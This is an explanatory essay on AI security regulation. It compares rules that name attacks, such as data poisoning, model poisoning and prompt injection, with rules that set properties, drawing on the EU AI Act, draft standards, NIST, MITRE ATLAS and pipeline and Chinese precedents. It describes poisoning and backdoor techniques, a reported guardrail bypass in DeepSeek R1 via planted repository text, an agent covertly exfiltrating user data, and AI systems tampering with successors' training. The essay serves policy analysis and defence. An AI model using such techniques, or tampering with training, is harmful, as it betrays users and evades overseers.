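# Should AI safety rules name specific attacks or the properties a system must keep?

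## How AI training is attacked and how rules try to prevent it

An AI model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can change the data, the training code or the finished model can change how the model behaves. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to write rules against such tampering. The rules can take two main forms. A *named-attack requirement* lists the attacks that a developer must prevent, detect or test for. A *property requirement* states what must remain true of the system, whatever the attack. The choice between them matters in practice because researchers keep finding new attacks and somebody has to check that developers comply.

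One paragraph of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, both requires a property and names specific attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' use, output or performance. A developer whose system falls to a previously unknown method may still have breached this property requirement. The same paragraph also calls for measures, where appropriate, against a list of attacks that includes data poisoning and model poisoning, so the developer at least knows what to work on.

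### The training pipeline and who can tamper with it

The training pipeline is the steps that produce a model, from collecting data to releasing the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these steps for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model. Developers first gather a large amount of raw text from the internet, much of it poor. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of that text. Developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the main model answers prompts, and training adjusts its weights to make answers that the reward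 model scores highly more likely.

Almost anyone can reach the first of these steps. As *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes the field, a stranger can place poisoned content on the web and wait for developers to collect it, while attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some datasets are little more than lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content.

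This has apparently happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories that fed the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so it is the attacker's own version of events. They also note that an outside attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive the developer's filters, or how it will affect the model if it does.

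Fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tampering with it generally takes an insider. The insider need not be an employee. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, observe that developers often get this data from external contractors, and an attacker could become one. Insiders can also study the filters and prepare data that will pass them, which outsiders usually cannot do.

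Attackers can also target the reward model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a small set of poisoned examples could train the reward model to give distorted scores whenever a certain phrase appears. Reinforcement learning then carries the distortion into the main model. If the company trains on user feedback, outsiders can attack at this stage by coaxing bad answers out of a model and rating them highly. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) identifies another target, the environment in which the developer records practice runs.

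Attackers can target more than the training data. *SoK* (2026), a study of attackers who collude, counts eight parties to a machine-learning pipeline, including the suppliers of code and ready-made models and whoever runs the training. The party running the training can alter the model's behaviour through the training settings, without touching the data.

At the end of the pipeline, an attacker with access to the developer's systems could replace the finished weights with a doctored copy. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence is checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. They propose that developers sign each saved version of the model and verify its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. These measures don't help if the developer is the attacker. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) treats that as a separate case and gives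 the example of a company whose agent covertly sends users' data to the company.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to attack AI training. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, with terrorists less likely to succeed. They also include AI systems that might one day tamper with the training of their successors. These are two analysts' judgements, and there are few known incidents to test them against.

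### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. In the crudest version, an attacker mislabels training examples so that the model makes more mistakes in general. Developers usually notice because the model's accuracy on ordinary tests drops.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of the training images for an image classifier and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the wrong label.

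An invented case with numbers shows how people measure this. A company trains a model to recognise road signs, and an attacker has slipped in photographs of stop signs that carry a small yellow square and the label "speed limit". The company tests the finished model on 1,000 ordinary photographs and it gets 980 right, as good as any clean model. Now someone tests it on 200 stop signs with the yellow square, and it calls 190 of them speed limits. The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the behaviour the attacker wanted:

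attack success rate = 190 / 200 = 95%

The attacker needs both results, the 95% with the square and the 98% without it. Souly and colleagues likewise define their attacker as someone who wants the backdoor to work when the trigger is present and the model to behave normally when it is absent. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that the trigger in a language model can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing.

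Model poisoning, in the AI Act's sense, is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on. Suppose the road-sign company had downloaded a general image model and trained it further on its own clean photographs. If the supplier's model already had the yellow-square backdoor, the company could do everything right with its data and still sell a compromised product. Backdoors in pre-trained models can persist through later fine-tuning, Vassilev and colleagues report, and through additional safety training. (NIST uses the term more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters.)

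An attack success rate means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A filter that removes every yellow square appears to work well until the attacker learns about it and picks another trigger. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an *adaptive attack*. A defence tested only against attackers who do not know about it has not been tested rigorously.

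### Laws, standards and guidance

The rules against these attacks differ a good deal in legal force. The AI Act legally binds the companies within its scope, and authorities can fine those that break it. Its requirements are general, and the detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a developer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that the developer has met the legal duties the standard covers.

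A voluntary standard can look much the same but carry no such benefit. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the title of European Standard, comes from one of Europe's official standards organisations, and contains many provisions that begin "Developers shall". These provisions bind only those who adopt the standard or agree to it in a contract. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations, which is a good sign that the standard is not harmonised.

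Official guidance is weaker still. The NIST catalogue, for example, is voluntary and does not have the force of law, according to its front matter. But guidance can matter in practice. In 2024 the law firm Lewis Silkin complained that the AI Act "does little to explain" the attacks it lists, and referred clients to an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue. Guidance also tends to develop into formal standards. The ETSI standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK.

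### Who checks, and from when

Developers do the first check on many high-risk AI systems themselves. The alternative is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists the kinds of system for which a body can seek designation. The list covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act). The only uses it covers from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, are biometric: remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition. Developers of other Annex III systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own systems. Manufacturers of Annex I products can also skip the notified body by relying on harmonised standards, if the rules for that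 product allow it.

Regulators act mostly after a system is on the market. National market surveillance authorities do most of this work. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It can inspect premises, bring in outside experts, impose fines, and order a company to keep documents and give it access to a system.

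The ETSI standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them. It says developers and operators "should" use them, and standards use "shall" for requirements. A company can therefore claim to follow the standard without giving any outsider access to the model. No one checks whether companies follow the NIST guidance.

The AI Act's high-risk duties, including those in Article 15, do not yet apply. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. Under the amended one, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I. The European Union says it changed the timetable partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those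 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Two tests for a rule

*Does the rule cover attacks discovered after its adoption?* The AI Act's list of attacks dates from 2024 and will not bind any developer until December 2027. Research continues in the meantime. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them between 2021 and July 2024, and they warn that new discoveries may defeat many existing defences. A list can still cover some new attacks if its terms are broad. "Data poisoning", for example, includes many methods that nobody had thought of in 2024, so the test has to consider how a rule describes an attack as well as whether it names one.

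*Can an outsider tell whether the developer has met the rule?* The outsider might be an auditor, a notified body, a regulator or a customer, and usually sees only what the developer chooses or is required to show. In the road-sign case, a customer who ran the 1,000 ordinary photographs would see 98% accuracy and have no reason to suspect the yellow square. A rule that told the company to screen its training photographs for wrong labels would be fairly easy to check, because the outsider could inspect the screening record. A rule that the model must have no hidden behaviour would cover the square and every other trigger, but no tester can try every possible trigger. If the developer is also the attacker, a self-assessment gives no assurance under either rule.

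## What it means for a rule to name an attack

A rule can name attacks at three levels. The broadest is a family of attacks, such as data poisoning. The next is a technique within that family, such as buying an expired web domain that a dataset links to and replacing its content. The narrowest is a single published attack, which one group of researchers carried out on particular datasets.

The expired-domain attack has an entry at every level. Vassilev and colleagues file it under data poisoning in the NIST catalogue. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps its own catalogue of attacks on AI, which includes an entry on acquiring the domains, *Domains*, and a case study of the published attack. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study, *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and elsewhere studied ten large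 datasets and found domains that had once hosted the data and were now for sale. They called the attack "split-view" because the people who compiled the dataset and the developer who downloads it later can see different things at the same address.

A narrower name covers fewer attacks but gives the developer more guidance on what to do. If a rule names the expired-domain technique, the developer can ask whoever compiled the dataset for a checksum of every file and discard any file that no longer matches, though this also discards files that somebody has harmlessly resized. Checksums don't stop "frontrunning", in which the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site just before the compilers copy it, because the bad text is already there when they calculate the checksum. According to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, allied governments' security agencies named frontrunning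 separately in joint guidance in May 2025. A rule against "data poisoning" would cover both techniques without describing either. A rule that named only the published split-view attack would be of little use, since a developer could comply by checking ten datasets.

### What a list of attacks does

Lists also differ in how they affect the developer's duty. A list can *limit* the duty. If developers must protect their systems "against data poisoning and model poisoning", the rule doesn't require them to protect against other attacks. A list can *illustrate* the duty, as when developers must protect their systems against attacks "such as" those two. It can also *specify which attacks to test* without narrowing the duty.

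Suppose an intruder replaces the road-sign company's finished weights with a doctored copy, without touching the training data or any pre-trained component. The company has complied if the list is limiting, but may be in breach if it is illustrative. If the list only determines which tests the company must run, the company may be in breach of its general duty even though it passed them.

A list of narrow techniques that begins with "such as" can therefore leave a company with a wider duty than a closed list of broad families of attacks. Phrases like this matter as much as the names themselves, and Article 15(5) of the AI Act contains several.

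### Article 15(5), clause by clause

Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering unintentional problems and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate interference. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this makes the robustness duty stricter, perhaps because developers have more control over their own errors than over other people's attacks.

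The division makes the developer's duty depend on someone else's intentions. If the road-sign company finds 300 photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit", the problem falls under Article 15(4) if a contractor was careless and Article 15(5) if the contractor was hostile. The company may never find out which, because the photographs look the same either way. Nolte and colleagues add that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers accidents as well as attacks, yet a certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

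The general duty in the opening sentence of Article 15(5) names no attack, but it describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties" who try to change the system's use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". This partial threat model limits who the attackers are, but not what they know or how they get in. A company that plants a backdoor in its own product is not a third party. A contractor hired to label photographs who abuses their permission to handle the data is a harder case, because it is arguable whether that person is "unauthorised".

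The Act's next sentence requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues argue that the law could not sensibly require full protection, because nobody can foresee every attack and even defences against known attacks are incomplete once attackers adapt to them. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The Act allows some risk to remain, so a successful attack does not prove that the Act was breached.

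**The list.** Only then come the names. The technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate" measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

- attacks that manipulate the training data set (data poisoning);
- attacks that manipulate pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning);
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion);
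- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model;
- model flaws.

The list does not limit the duty, because the solutions "shall include" these measures, and Nolte and colleagues also call the list non-exhaustive. It is not a firm minimum either, because the measures are required only "where appropriate". A company that trains its model from scratch can reasonably skip measures against model poisoning, but another might cite "where appropriate" to avoid paying for the detection of poisoned data. The European Commission's summary above the article omits "where appropriate" from the list, though the Commission warns on the page that its summaries have no legal force.

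The list goes further than the general duty in one place. An attacker who works out from a model's answers whose medical records were in the training data has not changed the system's use, outputs or performance. The list covers that attack under confidentiality, but the general duty, read literally, does not.

"Model flaws", the last item on the list of named attacks, differs from the others because a flaw is not an attack. Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart for the term in machine-learning research. It could mean ordinary coding errors, but the other items exploit models that work as designed. The researchers propose reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. On that reading, the item comes close to a property requirement.

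The list also applies only to "AI specific vulnerabilities", which the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows hand-written rules. Poisoned photographs meet this test because such a program has no training data to poison. The intruder who breaks into a server to swap the weights does not, because the same intruder could swap the hand-written rules. Under this test, the list does not cover the swapped weights, and the company's duty to prevent the swap comes only from the general sentence.

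The list does direct attention to the parts of a system. Nolte and colleagues take it to mean that developers must assess the training data, pre-trained components, inputs and model individually, rather than only testing the whole. The cybersecurity guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also treats the parts of the paragraph as separate tasks, with different chapters on the general level of cybersecurity, resistance to alteration and data vulnerabilities.

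### The draft standard, prEN 18282

The harmonised standard intended for Article 15(5) is still a draft and may change. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, released the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), for public comment in May 2026. The Act's list of attacks appears almost word for word in the draft's scope and in the original proposal for the standard, which BSI, the British standards body, has published.

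In clauses 5 to 9 of the draft, the developer first analyses the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the risks that matter, which makes the Act's "where appropriate" somewhat more specific. Clause 10 then divides the Act's sentence into 25 combinations, with a heading for each of the five families and, under each, separate headings for prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

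For data poisoning, the road-sign company might fill in the row this way. It prevents poisoning by restricting who can edit the photographs, and detects it by looking for stop signs with the wrong label. It responds by halting the training run, and resolves the problem by removing the bad photographs and training again. To control the damage, it might have a human confirm the system's readings until the new model is ready. These measures are invented, but they show why the five verbs are useful, since a company that thought only about prevention would have no plan for what to do if it found the yellow squares.

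Clause 10 also has a sixth heading, on threats to generative AI models, which matches no item in the Act's list. According to the contents list in the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), this section takes up a page at most and has no subheadings, while each of the five families has a full set.

Clause 11 is where the attack names determine what testers test. It has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, the exploitation of models or algorithms, and pass criteria. Adversarial testing has a separate heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows. Poisoning resistance has no such heading, although adaptive attacks matter there too. The heading "composite and red-team testing" does not belong to any family of attacks. A red team attacks a system as a real adversary would, so it can in principle try attacks that nobody has listed.

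If following the finished standard brings a presumption of conformity, a company that has worked through the 25 headings and passed the tests will have little legal reason to look further. The Act's list is open, but the standard could close it in practice. The extent of this effect will depend on how much clauses 7 and 8, which cover identifying vulnerabilities and threats, require developers to look beyond the named families. The draft also allows developers to justify alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable.

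### How the draft's definitions change the list

A standard's definitions can widen a law's list of attacks without anyone amending the law. In the AI Act, data poisoning is an attack on "the training data set". The definition in prEN 18282 also covers the poisoning of data used during inference, when a finished model is run to get an answer, or retrieval, when some systems look up documents to help them answer.

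Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that consults a folder of treatment guidelines, and somebody alters a dosage in one of the files. The chatbot now gives dangerous advice, though its training data and weights have not changed. This is not data poisoning under the Act's wording. It may still come under "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and it certainly looks like an attempt to alter the system's outputs, which the general duty covers. The draft's definition of data poisoning does include it, so the measures and tests under that heading should apply to the folder too.

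The extension is sensible, but it blurs the draft's categories. If the altered file contained instructions to the chatbot instead of a false dosage, the attack would also fit the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will later read. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues separates data poisoning, which requires control of some training data, from indirect prompt injection, which requires control of documents or web pages that the model reads when it is running. A company that used both texts could record the same incident under two names.

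CEN-CENELEC's draft also broadens the definition of model poisoning. The Act's term covers only pre-trained components used in training, while the draft adds manipulation of the model's parameters, architecture or training process. It would therefore include the swapped weights and the hostile contractor who runs the training and changes the settings. The draft defines model flaws as exploited weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. A note adds that they can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", a description that seems to fit almost any successful attack on a model.

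None of this changes the Act. A court would start from the Act's words, and a company that ignored the standard could argue that "data poisoning" means what the Act describes just before that bracketed term. But companies that follow the standard would use its broader meanings.

### ETSI's "such as"

The voluntary ETSI standard combines a duty and named attacks differently. Its firm duty is in provision 5.1.2-2, under which developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Provision 5.1.3-1 requires them to analyse threats and manage risks, and adds that this work "should" address attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference", so the named attacks are examples within a recommendation.

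Two of the three examples are attacks on privacy. Model inversion infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference works out whether a particular record was in that data. Only data poisoning involves tampering with training. The sentence does not mention model poisoning, which would matter a good deal if the list were exhaustive.

The duty to withstand attacks may be narrower than it looks, because a rule with no list of attacks can still have a narrow reach if one of its terms is narrowly defined. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model "by introducing specially crafted inputs", and counts data poisoning as a type of it. An intruder who replaces the weights introduces no inputs, and it is unclear whether the definition covers someone who tampers with the training settings. A lawyer could also argue that the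 definition does not apply, because the provision refers to "adversarial AI attacks" and the definition to an "adversarial attack".

The surrounding provisions rely more on ongoing procedures than on named attacks. Developers and operators must redo the threat analysis whenever they introduce or update a setting. Developers must manage the risk from functions that the system does not need, such as image input in a text-only product. If they find a threat that they cannot fix, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Operators choose their controls partly by cost and by how much risk their organisation is willing to bear. These provisions apply to a new attack as much as to data poisoning, provided that the developer has noticed the new attack.

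### Where the names come from

Lawmakers and standards writers mostly take the names of attacks from catalogues that security specialists maintain. The NIST catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Each class has a number, but the same name can have several numbers because the catalogue is sorted partly by the harm done. The part on predictive AI lists model poisoning as an attack on a system's availability, an attack on its integrity, and an attack through the supply chain. Vassilev and colleagues say they aim to provide a "common language" for future standards, and they include a glossary for non-experts. They present the terms as a starting point, not a complete list.

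MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), usually called ATLAS, covers an attacker's campaign from start to finish. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. Under these are techniques and sub-techniques, each labelled by maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised. ATLAS is much more detailed than the AI Act's list of five items, and it separates steps that the NIST catalogue treats together. For example, it has separate entries for buying the domain and publishing the poisoned data in the expired-domain attack.

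That level of detail suits a security team that wants to follow an intruder's steps, but not a legal duty. ATLAS includes an entry for reading a company's technical blog, so a rule that required developers to prevent everything in the catalogue would require them to stop people from reading what they publish. Whoever writes the rule has to choose which entries to include, and the maturity labels would help. A cautious regulator might start with the techniques marked "realised", though this would leave out attacks that researchers have shown to work but nobody has yet used in a real attack.

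The third main source is OWASP, an open community of software security specialists that publishes guides to common weaknesses. ETSI cites OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide to threats and controls, at the start of each of the standard's first nine principles. The principle on evaluating threats also cites ATLAS and the NIST catalogue. The standard's references to OWASP and ATLAS have no date, which under ETSI's rules means they refer to the latest version. Its NIST reference is dated and refers to the 2023 edition, although NIST had published a new one nine months before ETSI adopted the standard. None of these references is binding, so a company can meet the standard without reading any of the catalogues.

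### The case for naming attacks

The best reason to name attacks is fairness to the companies that have to obey. A developer required to "take measures against data poisoning" at least knows what to look up, while a duty to "be resilient" gives it little idea of what to do. But naming attacks helps only if the names have clear meanings. The law firm Lewis Silkin, relying on the earlier NIST catalogue, wrote that the Act requires resilience against four types of attack, namely poisoning, abuse, privacy and evasion. The Act does not mention abuse attacks, in which somebody plants false information in a legitimate source, and it does list model flaws, which the four types leave out. If a law firm can end up with a different list from the one in the Act, a small developer can too. The definitions in prEN 18282 should help with this, whatever their other faults.

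Naming attacks also helps the firms that know least about security. In its impact assessment for the Act, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the European Commission conceded that businesses have to make products that work anyway, but it wanted the requirements in law so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". The Commission was defending general requirements on accuracy and robustness, but its argument also applies well to lists of attacks. A large AI laboratory employs people who read the research on poisoning and would guard against it without being told, while a ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants may not know about poisoning unless a rule names it.

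But "where appropriate" leaves that same company to decide which items on the list apply to it, which takes expertise it lacks. A firmer list would set a better minimum standard. For example, it could require every developer that uses outside data to check for poisoning, and let those with an unusual system explain why they should be exempt. Some companies would do unnecessary work, but that seems reasonable if the checks take little effort.

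Finally, shared names let a hospital compare what two suppliers do about data poisoning, and let a regulator count incidents across countries. The NIST catalogue is meant to provide such names, which are useful even where no rule requires anything. But the names are only partly shared. If the hospital's contract promised protection against data poisoning, the supplier would be responsible for the altered dosage file under the definition in prEN 18282, but not under ETSI's, which covers only malicious data in training datasets.

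## What it means for a rule to name a property

The hospital could avoid the argument over the words "data poisoning" by writing a property into its contract. The supplier would promise that nobody can change the chatbot's treatment advice without the hospital's permission. That promise covers the altered dosage file, a doctored model and methods that nobody has invented yet. But the supplier would still have to work out how to keep it, and the hospital has no obvious way to check whether the supplier has.

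Some property requirements set a figure that a tester can measure, while others state little more than an aim. Regulators of pipelines, banks and chemical plants have argued about the difference for decades, and their categories apply fairly well to AI.

### Ends or means, specific or broad

In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese classifies rules in two ways. The first is whether a rule commands an action (a *means*), such as installing a particular type of valve, or a result (an *end*), such as keeping sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level. The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem, as both of those "micro" rules do, or the ultimate problem, as "macro" rules do. Macro rules can also command either an action, such as running a safety management programme, or a result, such as avoiding transport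 accidents.

*Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (Healey, 2023) applies this grid to cybersecurity but slightly changes one of its distinctions. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, calls a rule micro if its demands are concrete and macro if they are general. This usually gives the same result as Coglianese's definition, but not always. Suppose a rule says that no chatbot may ever recommend a fatal dose. Healey would call it specific because it is concrete, while Coglianese would call it broad because it addresses the ultimate problem.

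The table uses Healey's version because how concrete a rule is greatly affects whether anyone can check it. Two of the table's clauses come from China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | Different people must label the training data and review the labels (State Administration for Market Regulation) | At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of the listed risks (State Administration for Market Regulation) |
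| **Broad** | Developers and operators must analyse threats and manage risks (ETSI) | The system must be resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance (AI Act, Article 15(5)) |

Property requirements belong in the right-hand column and process requirements in the left. A requirement that names an attack can go in either. "Screen the training photographs for wrong labels" goes in the left because it prescribes a means of stopping one kind of data poisoning. "Poisoning tests must have an attack success rate below 1%" goes in the right because it sets an end to be achieved.

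People use "outcome-based" for more than one kind of rule in the right-hand column. Healey uses it for specific ends, but others also apply it to broad aims. American financial regulators have tried both. In a 2003 letter, they told the most important clearing and settlement firms to achieve "recovery and resumption within two hours" of a disruption. In a similar letter in 2020, they told the boards of financial firms to decide for themselves how much disruption their firms could tolerate and to stay within that limit. Both letters concern outcomes, but only the 2003 letter gave examiners a figure to hold every firm to. Coglianese found that some people even call a rule "performance-based" when it only requires a company to manage its risks, and he describes such labelling as "inconsistent and misleading". So a proposal for "outcome-based" AI rules could mean a specific target, a broad aim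 or just a requirement that companies manage their risks.

A rule can also state an end and still leave the developer no choice of method. The US Office of Management and Budget, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, considers it "misleading and inappropriate" to call a rule a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it. Suppose a rule required that nobody be able to swap a model's released weights without detection. Most developers today would probably meet it with checksums and digital signatures, so until somebody invented a better method, the rule would differ little in practice from one that required those.

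### The fifteen-day patch

In May 2021 ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down for six days as a precaution, and panic buying led to shortages at filling stations along the East Coast, according to *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), a briefing by the industrial security firm Dragos. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued two emergency directives in 2021, the second of which contained detailed technical measures.

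One of them, which the briefing reprints, set deadlines for installing patches, the updates that fix software flaws. On ordinary IT systems, a company had to install a patch within 15 days of its release if the flaw was rated "Critical" and was on the government's list of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. A company that could not do so had to record its reasons and install the patch within 30 days of the flaw's listing. For the systems that control the pipeline itself, companies had 35 days to test a patch and another 35 to install it, and could leave a patch out if they justified doing so.

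Trade associations complained from the start that the directive was too prescriptive and ignored the differences between companies' systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). Companies could ask to use alternative measures, and the TSA received more than 380 such requests for the roughly 100 pipeline systems covered. The TSA received no reports that the directive had disrupted operations. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said the agency had "screwed this up", according to The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*.

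C4ISRNET's opinion piece *In the pipeline* (2023) stated the objection to the patching rule more usefully. Dividing a network into sealed-off sections or restricting who can log in also makes attacks harder, as patching does. A company that had already done both still had to meet the 15-day deadline unless it obtained an exemption.

In July 2022 the TSA replaced the directive with one it described as "performance-based – rather than prescriptive" (TSA, 2022). Under a later renewal, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (TSA, 2024), a company needs a strategy that keeps its critical patches "current", and must give priority to flaws on the government's list. But it chooses its own timetable and method of ranking patches. The TSA approves the company's overall security plan and then inspects the company against it.

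Healey argued in 2023 that critics had mislabeled the 15-day rule. It set a specific, measurable outcome, which made it "one of the most performance-based cyber regulations ever". He wrote that the critics really wanted a broader rule about management or principles. That description fits the replacement, which mostly requires a company to write a strategy and follow it.

His argument about the original is weaker. Coglianese gives inspecting equipment at a fixed interval as an example of a prescriptive rule, and installing a patch by a fixed date looks like the same kind of command. Healey has since moved towards this view, using the 15-day deadline as an example of "regulating for means" in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* (2026).

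The rule is hard to classify because an installed patch is both a result someone must achieve and a means of keeping intruders out. AI rules can be ambiguous in the same way. "No more than one training photograph in 1,000 may have the wrong label" sets a target for the people who label the photographs, but for the driver whose car reads the road signs, meeting that target is only a means. Whoever drafts a property requirement must decide how close the property should be to the eventual harm. A property close to the harm leaves the developer more freedom but is usually harder to measure.

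Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, drew a different lesson from the episode. He wrote in the full title of *Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dempsey, 2022) that regulation is not performance-based "if outcomes can't be measured". He concluded that policymakers would have to combine management requirements with specific technical ones for the time being. The TSA has kept its new approach. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) describes a version that still ties patching to the pipeline company's own documented risk assessment.

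The flexible rule also moved work from the companies to the regulator. Anyone can check whether a company met a 15-day deadline, but judging whether its timetable suits its risks takes expertise, and the Congressional Research Service reported that some analysts doubted the TSA had enough staff with the right skills.

### A pass mark that stands in for safety

China's standard for generative AI services offered to the public, which took effect in November 2025, sets numerical requirements for an AI system's behaviour. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of AI services.

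| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
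| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% figure for answers is the only pass mark in the body of the standard. The other pass marks, and all the sample sizes, are in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference". The body also sets a threshold in a rule about means, which bars developers from using any data source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".

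The samples are large enough to measure what the standard sets out to measure. For a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 90%, the typical sampling error on 1,000 questions is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about one percentage point

A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would reach the pass mark in only about 3% of tests, while one at 92% would reach it in about 99%. The paired tests on refusals are also well designed, because a model that refused everything could get a perfect score for safe answers but would fail on the questions it should answer.

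A model can reach the 90% and still fail completely on some risks. The standard lists 31 risks, and the question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 that concern political content or discrimination. In a bank of 2,000, a model could fail every question on three of those risks, including the promotion of terrorism, and still score about 92.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The list also treats very different things as safety risks, from inciting the subversion of state power to infringing copyright. A high score means the model mostly avoids what the Chinese authorities want it to avoid, which overlaps only partly with safety in the ordinary sense.

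Coglianese warns that specific targets can encourage companies to teach to the test. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. If those questions overlap with the ones in the final assessment, part of the score will reflect what the model has memorised. The appendix calls for monthly updates to the question banks, which should limit the problem.

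A backdoor would almost certainly survive all of these tests. The questions would not contain the trigger, and the training data checks would do little better. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in their experiments. If an attacker planted that many in a collection of a billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one. The software would scan 100 million documents, about 25 of them planted. Even if it recognised all 25, the data would pass, because a 98% pass mark allows two million bad documents in a sample that size.

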